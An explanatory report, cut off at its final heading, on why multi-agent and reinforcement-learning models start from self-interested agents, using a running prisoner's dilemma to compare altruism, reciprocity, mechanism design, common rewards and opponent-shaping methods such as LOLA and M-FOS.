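# Self-interest and reciprocity as starting points for reinforcement-learning and multi-agent models

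## What does it mean to call an agent in a model self-interested?

Economists, biologists and computer scientists often study cooperation by building models of interacting agents. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, firm, animal or piece of software. The modeller specifies what each agent can do, what it receives as a result and what it aims for, then works out or simulates how the agents behave together. In most of these models, each agent's aim depends only on what it receives itself. Researchers call such agents self-interested and ask under what conditions they cooperate anyway.

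An agent in a model is self-interested, or self-regarding, if its utility depends only on its own material payoff. Its material payoff is the money, points or resources it gets from the interaction, and its utility is whatever quantity its choices maximise. An agent whose utility depends partly on what others receive has other-regarding preferences, which economists also call social preferences.

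### One agent and its reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting this policy to get more reward over time. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process.

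The agent maximises the sum of present and future rewards, called the return, and later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 today. With γ at 0, the agent considers only r₀. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. This interpretation becomes important when agents meet repeatedly, because how long they can expect to keep interacting affects how much future reward each has to protect.

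Patience and selfishness are separate settings. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.99 can be far-sighted and still count only its own payoff. It is also possible to set γ to 0 and have the agent give heavy weight to its neighbour's immediate payoff.

Murphy notes that choosing a policy for its expected return is an instance of maximising expected utility. Reward in reinforcement learning therefore plays the same role as utility in economics. The designer writes the reward function, and the mathematics does not limit what it can include. With a single agent, the question of whose payoff to include does not arise.

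### Several agents, several rewards

A Markov game puts several agents into one changing environment. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in 1953 as the "stochastic game", and the two terms now usually mean the same thing. The game has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent maximises its own return, though its reward can depend on what the other agents do. Researchers have applied this definition unchanged to agents built from language models, for instance in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025).

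The relationship between the agents' reward functions determines the kind of game. In a zero-sum game the rewards always add up to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In a common-payoff game all agents receive the same reward. General-sum games have neither restriction, so they can mix conflict with shared interest.

Whether an agent is self-interested depends on what its reward includes. The phrase "each agent maximises its own reward" doesn't settle the question, because it is true both of a group of egoists and of a team in a common-payoff game, where every member receives the team's total. In many experiments, the environment gives, for example, one point to whichever agent eats an apple, and that point is the material payoff. Agents trained only on their own points are self-interested. The designer can also add another term, called an intrinsic reward, and the agent then maximises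 the sum, which may include the apples other agents eat.

Learning also becomes less stable when several agents learn at once. Murphy describes the simplest approach, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment and applies ordinary single-agent methods. Such an agent is called a naive learner. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that this approach is valid only as long as the other agents keep their policies fixed. It fails when they are learning too, because the learner's environment then changes as their policies change.

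### The running game

The smallest example of the trouble self-interest can cause has two players, one state and two actions. *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) uses a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs, scaled to the smallest whole numbers, are as follows. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
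| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Call this the running game. Very different models of motivation make predictions about these same four cells, which allows a comparison by arithmetic.

Suppose the players meet only once, choose at the same moment, and count only their own points. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 6 points and cooperating earns 4. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. It is also better when a player is unsure what the other will do. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4p on average and defecting earns 6p + (1 − p), or 1 + 5p. The advantage of defecting is therefore 1 + p, which ranges from one point when the other is certain to defect to two points when the other is certain to cooperate.

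Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, though they could have gotten 4 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could move from 4 to 6 by defecting.

By the same arithmetic, a naive learner's estimate of what cooperation earns is an estimate of 4p, where p is the other player's probability of cooperating. If that player is also learning, p drifts and the learner's averages become outdated. This does little harm to the learner's choice in a single-round game, because defection earns more at every p. It matters much more in repeated games where the learner's current choice can change p in later rounds.

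A situation with this structure, in which each agent does better by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to Markov games, where "cooperate" and "defect" name whole policies (cleaning a shared river, stripping an orchard bare) instead of single moves. Such a game is a social dilemma if the group's total payoff is higher when any one agent cooperates, each agent does better by defecting in at least some circumstances, and every agent prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. The running game meets all three. For the first condition, one player's switch from defecting to cooperating raises the total from 6 to 8 if the other cooperates, and from 2 to 6 if the other defects.

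### Maximising utility and being selfish

The argument for defection assumed that each player maximises some utility, and that this utility consists only of the player's own points. Writers often conflate these two assumptions. People who say that "rational" players must defect have usually inferred the second from the first.

Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, separates the material outcomes of an interaction from the players' preferences. He calls the rules of the interaction and its material consequences a "game protocol", which specifies who can do what and how much money each player ends up with. A protocol becomes a game when someone specifies the players' preferences over the possible courses of play. Game theory does not require those preferences to depend only on a player's own money. Players may also care what others get and how the money came about; as Weibull remarks, you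 may not want to accept money that you know to be stolen.

His main example is a simple bargaining experiment. A proposer can offer a responder either half of a sum or a tenth of it. The even split takes effect at once, but the responder can accept or reject a tenth, and rejection leaves both with nothing. If both players care only about money, the responder will take the tenth, and the proposer, knowing this, will offer it. But if the responder would rather both get nothing than accept a tenth, a proposer who knows this offers half, *even if the proposer is entirely selfish*. Both players then maximise utility and neither makes an error. Each player can strictly rank the three possible courses of play in six ways, so this one protocol covers 36 different games.

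Experimenters found that many real responders reject small offers, and some took this as evidence against game theory's notion of equilibrium. Weibull replied that the experimenters had tested several assumptions together, and the weak one was plainly that responders prefer a little money to none.

Likewise, in the running game, a player who dislikes exploiting a cooperator might get a utility of only 3 from the 6 points won that way, though the points themselves are unchanged. Against a cooperator, this player gets a utility of 4 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and so cooperates. Against a defector, cooperating still gives 0 and defecting 1, so the player defects. If unsure what the other will do, the player cooperates whenever the probability that the other cooperates is above one half. These choices are as consistent as an egoist's and maximise a utility function just as well, so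 maximising utility does not imply selfishness. If the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma table are utilities, defection dominates by definition, but if they are points or dollars, whether it dominates depends on the players' preferences.

On one standard reading, the statement that people maximise utility is deliberately empty, because utility can represent any motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* traces this reading to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 redefined utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to bring about. Agents then maximise utility by definition, and the theory can apply to a bee or a firm without any guess about inner states. But the theory alone predicts very little. The predictions come from what the modeller puts into the utility function, and "only one's own payoff" is one substantive hypothesis among several.

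In a passage of his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), the economist Amartya Sen complained that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent the person's interests, welfare, view of what should be done and actual choices. Someone with no use for these distinctions, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". Martins, in a paper on Sen's work, explains that Sen distinguished rationality as consistency of choice from rationality as the pursuit of self-interest. A person who gives up points to spare a stranger is irrational only under the second account.

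A designer writes an artificial agent's reward function before the agent acts, so one can check whether its objective is selfish by reading the code. Its behaviour may not match that objective, since a badly trained agent with a selfish objective may cooperate by mistake. Economists, by contrast, have to infer utility from choices. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty because it infers a reward function from behaviour.

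### Altruism, fairness and two kinds of reciprocity

A utility function can include other people in several ways. Under fixed altruism, an agent's utility is its own material payoff plus another person's multiplied by a constant λ, the altruism weight. The weight stays the same however the other person behaves.

Inequity aversion is a dislike of gaps between one's own payoff and others' payoffs. The dislike is usually stronger when one receives less than when one receives more.

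A reciprocal preference is a wish to help people who are kind and hurt people who are unkind, for its own sake and even at a personal loss. Rabin argued that most human altruism is conditional in this way, and that the same people who are generous to generous people will also make sacrifices to punish unkind ones.

Strategic reciprocity, by contrast, requires no concern for others. A self-interested agent returns both help and harm because doing so benefits it in the long run.

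Strategic reciprocity and a preference for reciprocity can be hard to tell apart from behavior alone. Rabin notes that in bargaining, a proposer may make a fair offer because they like fairness or because they fear the other side will reject an unfair one. The difference can show when the running game is played for only one round. An agent whose reciprocity is purely strategic then gains nothing by cooperating, so it defects. An agent with a strong enough preference for reciprocity may still cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate.

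### What "built in" can mean

Researchers can build reciprocity into an agent from the start, instead of hoping that learning will produce it, most directly through its reward. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) adds an intrinsic reward for answering helpful actions with help and harmful ones with harm. Willis and colleagues make a simpler change that is closer to fixed altruism. Each agent keeps a set fraction of its own reward, and the others share the rest equally. In both cases the agent still has to learn how to behave, but with a different objective.

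A designer can also write reciprocity into an agent's policy, or decision rule, without changing the reward. The classic case is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier systems for richer environments that first train a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, then switch between them using a hand-written rule. Such an agent reciprocates because a designer programmed it to, regardless of what it would have learned to do for reward.

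In their own experiments, the researchers built reciprocity into the training partners. They trained agents with a purely selfish reward, which they called innovators, alongside "imitators" rewarded for matching how well or badly the innovators treated others. The innovators learned to behave well because the imitators soon returned any bad behaviour. When the researchers removed the imitators and continued training, the innovators went back to free-riding. The innovators' objective had been selfish throughout, and their cooperation depended on training with partners who reciprocated.

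Finally, the modeller can change the model's structure, meaning who counts as a decision-maker or what a utility function may depend on. A common-payoff game does this crudely, by giving the whole group one reward. Rabin's subtler change lets a player's utility depend on beliefs about what the other player intends, which a table with one fixed number per player in each cell cannot represent.

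## Why do most models start from self-interest?

Not all models start from individual self-interest. A large part of multi-agent reinforcement learning gives a whole team one common reward, and researchers call this work "cooperative". Nandi and Eliott (2025) warn in *Cooperation as a Black Box* that the label often refers only to a shared utility function, though readers tend to think it implies something moral. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used benchmark, simulated soldiers learning to destroy an opposing army count as cooperative because they all receive the same reward.

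Another large part of the field studies zero-sum games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where the assumption of self-interest makes almost no difference. If one player gets x, the other gets −x. A player who gives the other's payoff an altruism weight of λ has a utility of x − λx, or (1 − λ)x. For any λ below 1, this is the player's own payoff multiplied by a positive number, so the player makes the same choices as a purely self-interested one.

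The self-interested default matters in mixed-motive games, such as the one used throughout this report, where the agents' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Modellers use it there because they think it describes real agents, because it provides a worst case for testing a set of rules, or only because it is convenient.

### The inheritance from economics

Francis Edgeworth, one of the founders of mathematical economics, wrote in 1881 that economics starts from agents "actuated only by self-interest", but he didn't think this was true of people. Sen (1977) pointed out in *Rational Fools* that Edgeworth described the typical man of his century as "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian". Bowles quotes him in *Machiavelli's Mistake* as saying that we give other people's happiness some weight, but less than our own, which in modern notation is an altruism weight between 0 and 1.

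Sen asked why Edgeworth would build a theory on a premise he believed to be false. Edgeworth did so partly because he thought the premise was close enough to the truth in war and trade, the two activities he applied it to. He was also answering an old question in moral philosophy about how far egoists would bring about the general good by accident.

His answer was a piece of mathematics about what economists now call the core. An outcome is in the core if it passes three tests: nobody could gain without someone else losing, nobody is worse off than without trade, and no group could do better by trading only among themselves. Edgeworth showed that, under certain general assumptions, every equilibrium of a competitive market is in the core. He also showed that as the number of traders of each type grows, the core shrinks towards those equilibria. These are results about egoists, and they hold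 whether or not any real person is one. (They are also weaker than they sound. Sen noted that someone who starts with almost nothing may still have almost nothing at a point in the core.)

Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn defended the same approach in their 1971 textbook on general equilibrium. They wanted to know whether a decentralised economy of self-interested people could, even in principle, produce a coherent result. Sen objected that "a specific concept of man is ingrained in the question itself". Economists who try to answer it have to assume egoism, and they never examine whether that assumption is realistic.

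Sen also thought that Edgeworth had considered too few alternatives. Edgeworth rejected the idea that people behave as utilitarians, counting everyone's happiness equally, and assumed that this left only egoism. But people also act for their families, friends, communities and classes. Sen argued that economics should allow for commitment, which is roughly acting on a principle or loyalty even at some cost to one's own welfare. A single preference ordering can't represent this, so he proposed also ranking the possible preference orderings, so that a person can have one set of preferences and think another set better. He added that allowing for commitment does not imply that human beings are "excessively noble".

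For several decades, laboratory evidence seemed to support the assumption that people are self-interested. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) recounts that from the 1950s experimental markets converged quickly on the prices that theorists had calculated for purely selfish traders. Experimenters took this as confirmation, but selfish and fair-minded traders behave alike in a competitive market with a standard good, because a trader who wants a fairer result has no way to bring one about.

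The prediction that people act selfishly fails when the same kinds of subjects play games in which one person's choice affects another's payoff. According to Bowles, between 40 and 60 percent of people cooperate in prisoner's dilemma experiments. He also cites estimates that 40 to 66 percent of subjects return favours even when doing so leaves them worse off, while only 20 to 30 percent behave as the selfish model predicts.

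Multi-agent researchers adopted economists' games and, with them, the question of whether egoists could learn to cooperate. This is a good question, and studying it requires assuming egoism. But the answer applies to people, or to machines built differently, only if they resemble the egoists in the model.

### Explaining cooperation without assuming it

If agents in a model already want to help each other, their cooperation explains very little. The biologist Robert Trivers and the political scientist Robert Axelrod both tried to explain cooperation without assuming it from the start. In 1971 Trivers argued that natural selection can favour helping an unrelated individual when the help is likely to be returned later. In the 1980s Axelrod asked when egoists would cooperate with no authority to make them.

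In the running game, defecting earns 1 + p points more than cooperating, where p is the probability that the other player cooperates. If a modeller supposes that players get a warm feeling from cooperating, worth b points, they cooperate whenever b is greater than 1 + p. If b is 2.5, they always cooperate, and if b is 1.5, they cooperate only when p is below 0.5. By choosing b after seeing the data, the modeller can fit nearly any result. Fehr and Schmidt describe a long-standing convention among economists against explaining puzzles by changing preferences, on the grounds that this opens "Pandora's Box".

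Some researchers think that assuming self-interest made sense when nobody could examine preferences rigorously, but that it no longer does. Experimenters can now test an assumed motive by designing games in which people with different motives would choose differently. When strangers play such games once and anonymously, many still return kindness, which strategic reciprocity cannot explain.

A defender of the selfish model could reply that people bring habits into the laboratory from a lifetime of repeated dealings. That may be true, but it means that the people in the experiment are not calculating their own advantage, and the defender must then place self-interest in the process that formed their habits. That process might not favour selfish preferences. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) derive conditions under which evolution selects against them.

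Starting from self-interest is a sound way to explain cooperation. If self-interested agents cooperate in a model, concern for others was not necessary for cooperation there, though it may still have been present in the real case. This approach has little bearing on engineering, since someone building a fleet of delivery robots can design them to cooperate without explaining where cooperation comes from.

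### Rules that hold against knaves

People who write rules have another reason to start from self-interest. In the 1740s the philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorsed the maxim that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except his private interest. If the rules make even a knave serve the public, the public does not depend on anyone's goodwill.

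Hume found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" and "false in fact", and offered two explanations. The first is that people behave worse in groups than alone, because their party will approve of whatever serves the party. The second is that assemblies decide by majority, so if 51 members out of 100 vote their own interest, the assembly acts as if the other 49 had no public spirit. A rule-maker therefore has to plan for knaves even when nearly half the members are honest.

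The economists' version of this programme is mechanism design, which works out rules, taxes and payments that lead self-interested agents to a good collective result. In the running game, a fine for defecting is enough. The temptation to defect is 1 + p, which is at most 2, so a fine of 3 makes cooperation the better choice for a selfish player whatever the other player does.

Spiteful people, whom Fehr and Schmidt also describe, are worse participants than knaves because they will accept a loss to make others worse off. Suppose a player's utility is its own points minus the other player's. If the other cooperates, cooperating gives this player 4 − 4 = 0 and defecting gives 6 − 0 = 6. If the other defects, cooperating gives 0 − 6 = −6 and defecting gives 1 − 1 = 0. Defecting gains this player 6 in both cases, so the fine of 3 that stopped the knave is too small to stop it. Self-interested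 players are a hard test for a set of rules, but designers who worry about sabotage also need to test against spiteful ones.

Rules designed for self-interested people may weaken the moral motives of people who are not purely self-interested. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, argues that mechanism designers usually know that people have moral motives but mistakenly assume that incentives leave those motives unchanged. Under this assumption, which he calls separability, the effects of a fine and of a conscience simply add up. Separability can fail because an incentive weakens a moral motive, which economists call crowding out.

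Suppose a player of the running game feels guilt worth 2.5 points when defecting. Since 2.5 is more than 1 + p at every p, this player always cooperates. If separability holds, adding a fine of 1 raises the total penalty for defecting to 3.5, which strengthens the reason to cooperate. But if the player comes to see the fine as the price of defecting and stops feeling guilty, only the fine remains. A fine of 1 is less than 1 + p whenever there is any chance that the other player will cooperate, so the player defects. A fine of 3 would have secured cooperation in either case, so the fine backfires only when it removes the guilt and is too small to deter defection by itself.

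Something like this seems to have happened at six day care centres in Haifa that began fining parents who collected their children late. The share of late pick-ups doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later. Bowles grants that other interpretations are possible.

He describes a better-controlled case from rural Colombia, where Juan Camilo Cardenas and colleagues recruited people who live off a forest. In groups, each person privately chose how much to take from a shared pool. The group did best if everyone held back, but each person did better by taking more. Over eight rounds, people took about midway between the group's best level and the selfish one. The experimenters then let some groups talk face to face, and these groups took less even though they couldn't make binding promises. Other groups could not talk but faced monitoring and a fine, which was too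 small to make full restraint the most profitable choice. They began close to the group's best level, drifted away after two rounds, and were almost entirely selfish in the last three. By then they were giving up only a fifth as much of their own income to protect the "forest" as the groups that could talk.

In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, an investor sent money to a trustee, named the amount wanted back, and could threaten a fine if less came. Trustees returned least under the threat of a fine, and most when the investor could have threatened one and chose not to. The third of investors who gave up the threat earned 50 percent more than those who used it. (The investors decided this for themselves, so other differences between them may account for part of the gap.)

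Bowles reviewed 41 experiments and found that separability commonly failed. In most of those cases incentives weakened moral motives, but in a few they strengthened them. For example, students at Hokkaido University contributed more to a common fund once they knew that other people would be punished for not contributing, although their own incentives had not changed. They had apparently been willing to contribute all along but feared that others would take advantage of them. A rule aimed at knaves can therefore also protect honest people from exploitation.

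Crowding out can occur only if an incentive can change an agent's motives. If an artificial agent's reward is a fixed sum written in code, a fine just adds a term to the sum, so separability holds by construction. The problem returns when people also take part. Even then, Hume's maxim is still good advice for testing rules, and it is the most defensible reason for putting selfish agents into a model. But it only justifies testing rules against selfish agents, not making one's own agents selfish.

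### Simplicity, and the habit of one agent

Self-interest is also the simplest assumption, because a selfish agent has no social parameters to set. If each agent has its own altruism weight for every other agent, a group of N needs N(N − 1) weights, which is 20 for five agents and 90 for ten.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, ran into several other costs when they gave learning agents a concern for others. With two agents, their utility function is

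u = (α·r₁^ρ + (1 − α)·r₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where r₁ is the agent's own reward, r₂ is the other's, α sets how selfish the agent is and ρ sets how much it minds inequality. The formula breaks down when rewards are negative, so the researchers had to treat gains and losses separately. Agents also get their rewards at different moments, which makes a step-by-step comparison misleading, so the researchers compared long-run returns instead. And each agent has to know what the others receive. A selfish agent needs only its own reward.

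All this makes the selfish model a good one to try first, but only for convenience. Setting the altruism weight to zero is still a modeling choice, and Fehr and Schmidt find that models with this setting often predict badly outside competitive markets.

Researchers often don't choose self-interest deliberately. Reinforcement learning began with one agent, and the easiest way to extend it is to run several naive learners side by side, each receiving its own reward from the environment. Wei and colleagues call multi-agent learning "a natural extension" of single-agent learning and compare its standard learners to the rational actors of classical economics, since each updates its policy only to get more reward for itself.

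In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) write that AI researchers are trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, which they call *machina economicus*. They also suggest that economists' theories about designing rules may suit such machines better than they suit people, because the machines may come closer to the ideal of rationality that the theories assume.

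Parkes and Wellman describe an agent that acts effectively towards specified goals, which need not be selfish. The selfishness comes from copying single-agent algorithms. Some researchers go further and object that AI design as a whole treats other agents as an afterthought.

### Agents that serve separate owners

Self-interest does seem to describe agents that work for different owners. Rival firms have their own trading programs, for example, and a buyer and a seller each have their own bargaining agent. No single designer can give these agents a common reward, and owners who pay for an agent will normally want it to serve their own interests.

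Even so, an owner who cares only about money may do better with an agent that has other aims. Suppose the running game is played in sequence, so the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. If the second player's agent is selfish, it will defect whatever the first player does. A selfish first player foresees this and defects too, so both owners get 1. If the second player's agent is instead known to match the first player's move, the first player gets 4 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. The owner of the matching agent then gets 4 instead of 1, even though the agent could have taken 6 by defecting.

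This works only if the first player can tell what sort of agent it is facing. An agent that departs from its owner's interest also isn't necessarily kinder. For example, Alger and Weibull mention a known result about firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. If rivals can see a manager's contract, the firm can earn more profit by rewarding the manager for sales as well as profits. The manager then produces more than a profit-maximiser would, and the rivals cut back.

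Bowles observes that employers look for workers with a strong work ethic and that banks prefer borrowers they trust, because no contract can cover everything that matters. People avoid doing business with the purely self-interested "economic man" when they can. We can therefore infer from separate ownership what the owners want, but not what kind of agent would best get it for them.

### Why not give everyone the same reward?

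If self-interest causes social dilemmas, an obvious remedy is to pay every agent the team's total. In the running game, both players would then receive the following:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8 | 6 |
| **Defect** | 6 | 2 |

Cooperating is now better by 2 if the other agent cooperates and by 4 if the other agent defects, so there is no longer a dilemma. But the agents still have to learn to cooperate, and a common reward makes that harder.

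The main difficulty with rewarding agents for a shared result is credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed. Suppose each member of a team tosses a coin to decide whether to work, which adds 1 point to the shared reward, or to idle, which adds nothing. An agent's own choice changes its reward by 1 point, but the other members' choices also change it randomly, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in a team of ten and about 5 in a team of a hundred. The number of trials an agent needs to detect its own effect grows roughly in proportion to team size.

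Learners can also free-ride when they have nothing to gain from it. Wei and colleagues cite this "lazy agent" problem as one reason why maximising the joint return works badly. If one agent learns a useful policy early, a second agent's early exploration gets in its way and lowers the team's reward. The second agent then learns to do as little as possible, and still collects the full team reward. Unlike a free-rider in a social dilemma, it would be better off if it learned to work.

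Researchers have developed methods for dividing the credit among agents. In value decomposition, a program learns a separate value for each agent's actions such that the values add up to the team's. In the game above, giving each player a value of 4 for cooperating and 1 for defecting produces the correct totals of 8 when both cooperate and 2 when both defect. When only one cooperates, the total is 5 instead of 6, but each player still picks the right action. A method called QMIX doesn't require the values to add up. It can combine them in any way as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's, so it can produce the correct 6. QMIX still has trouble when one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. For example, when two robots meet at a narrow door, each should go only if the other waits.

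These methods usually rely on central training, in which one program sees every agent's observations and actions. Wei and colleagues argue that central training scales poorly to large populations and that a "giant" agent with access to everything makes a system fragile and unrealistic. Central training is also unavailable when the agents belong to different owners.

A common reward offers no protection against outsiders either. An agent trained on the total will cooperate with a stranger who always defects, because the total is 6 if the agent cooperates and 2 if it defects. Over a hundred rounds the agent collects no points and the stranger collects 600, which is the best available result under the agent's objective. The designer can correct this by counting only the points of the agent's own team. The agent then defects, since 1 is more than 0. But it would also defect against a stranger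 who cooperates, since 6 is more than 4, so two teams that train their agents this way face the original dilemma again.

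## Can self-interested learners discover reciprocity by themselves?

In a single round of the running game, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can make its cooperation depend on what the other did before, so a selfish player may cooperate to protect its future payoffs. A learning program might still not find this strategic reciprocity by trial and error.

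### What repeated play allows

Suppose both players follow a rule of permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other defects, then defect in every later round. If both keep to the rule, each gets 4 per round. A player who breaks it gets 6 once and 1 in every round after that. Defecting therefore gains 2 points now and loses 3 points in each later round. With a discount factor of γ, those later losses are worth 3(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) today, which equals 3γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

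3γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 2

which simplifies to γ ≥ 0.4. If γ is the chance that the players will meet again, selfish players can sustain cooperation whenever that chance is at least 40 percent. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by going back to cooperation alone.

Milder retaliation deters defection only if players are more patient. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once and then return to cooperating, which earns 6 and then 0 points instead of 4 and 4. The player gains 2 points now and loses 4 in the next round, so defecting this way brings no net gain if γ is at least 0.5.

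Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, because a player who cooperates with someone who always defects loses a point each round without changing the opponent's later play. The infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, a result called the folk theorem. Selfish players can therefore cooperate in equilibrium, but the theory does not predict that they will.

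### Why naive learners end up defecting

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of naive learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for its victim. The researchers set γ to 0.96, well over the threshold of 0.5 calculated above for this game. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, which is enough to express tit-for-tat. Yet over 50 training runs the naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. Noisy data can't explain this, because the learners calculated exactly which small change to their policy would raise their return fastest.

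In the running game, two untrained learners both shift towards defection. Suppose a learner's partner cooperates with probability a after the learner cooperates and with probability b after it defects. Ignoring discounting, a learner that always cooperates averages 4a per round, and one that always defects averages 6b + (1 − b), or 1 + 5b. Against tit-for-tat, a is 1 and b is 0, so cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 1. But an untrained partner cooperates about half the time whatever the learner does, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3.5. The learner therefore defects more often, and so does its partner. Both a and b fall towards 0, where defecting still earns more than cooperating.

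Either learner could in principle escape by becoming more responsive. If a rose above two thirds and b fell below one third, the other learner would do better by cooperating and would learn to do so. But a naive learner calculates the benefit of retaliating as if its partner's policy were fixed, so its calculation leaves out any effect on what the partner learns.

The same failure appears in sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating or defecting takes many steps. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both take coins of either colour, as Foerster and colleagues' naive learners did, they average zero. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) still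 describes mutual defection as a common result when agents in such games learn independently.

### Shaping what the other agent learns

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a way out. Two players begin by choosing at random. One starts to defect more often after the other defects, which lowers b and so makes defection less profitable for the other. The other then learns to defect less. Researchers call this opponent shaping. The agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what another agent learns, but it still counts only its own payoff.

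Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea with a method called LOLA. Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first agent's expected return, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two policies. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁ while treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent first predicts the other's next learning step, Δθ₂, by supposing that the other is a naive learner trying to raise its own return. It then adjusts θ₁ to raise

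V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

The other agent's return depends on both policies, so its learning step also depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent's policy parameters. The LOLA agent differentiates through that step to calculate how a small change in its policy would alter what the other agent learns, and how much that would change the LOLA agent's own return.

Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and their play matched tit-for-tat in 81 percent of cases. When they estimated their gradients from sampled games, the average fell to −1.17 and the tit-for-tat share fell to 66 percent. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than naive learners do against each other, so a selfish agent would gain by switching to LOLA.

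However, LOLA requires access to the other agent's policy parameters, which a competitor is unlikely to share. In the Coin Game, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time when they had this access. When they had to infer the parameters from behaviour, they did so about 60 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected of an agent that ignores colour.

LOLA's assumption that the other agent is naive is also false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (Timon Willi and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each loses 100 points if they crash. The LOLA agents drove straight on, which works against most learners because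 they learn to swerve, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged about −86 points.

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, treats the learning process as a larger game and doesn't require a model of how the other agent learns. In each move of this game, the agent chooses a policy for one whole episode of the prisoner's dilemma and collects that episode's return. The opponent then updates its policy by whatever method it uses. After 100 moves, the opponent starts afresh. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find a way of choosing policies that earns a high return over the opponent's entire course of learning, whereas LOLA looks only a step or so ahead.

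This method first discovered how to exploit a naive learner. With the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against it, better than mutual cooperation. The naive learner averaged −2.14, less than it would have gotten by defecting in every round. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner became cooperative, then alternated between outright defection and a policy resembling extortion.

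Extortion, in the technical sense used here, means making cooperation the other player's best reply while keeping most of the gains. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that this is possible. In the running game, an extortioner could cooperate with probability 8/11 after mutual cooperation and 7/11 after exploiting its partner, and otherwise always defect. Against a partner who always cooperates, it cooperates in 70 percent of rounds and averages 4.6, while the partner averages 2.8. The partner has a reason to accept this, since always defecting would bring it only 1.

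Two M-FOS agents trained together averaged −1.01 and mostly played tit-for-tat. To get this result, Lu and colleagues first paired each agent only with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. M-FOS also has to observe both policies directly in the prisoner's dilemma, though in the Coin Game it sees only past play. Zhou and colleagues, who reward agents directly for reciprocating, object that M-FOS has to train against opponents that can be reset repeatedly, which real competitors would not agree to.

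### Cheaper ways to shape

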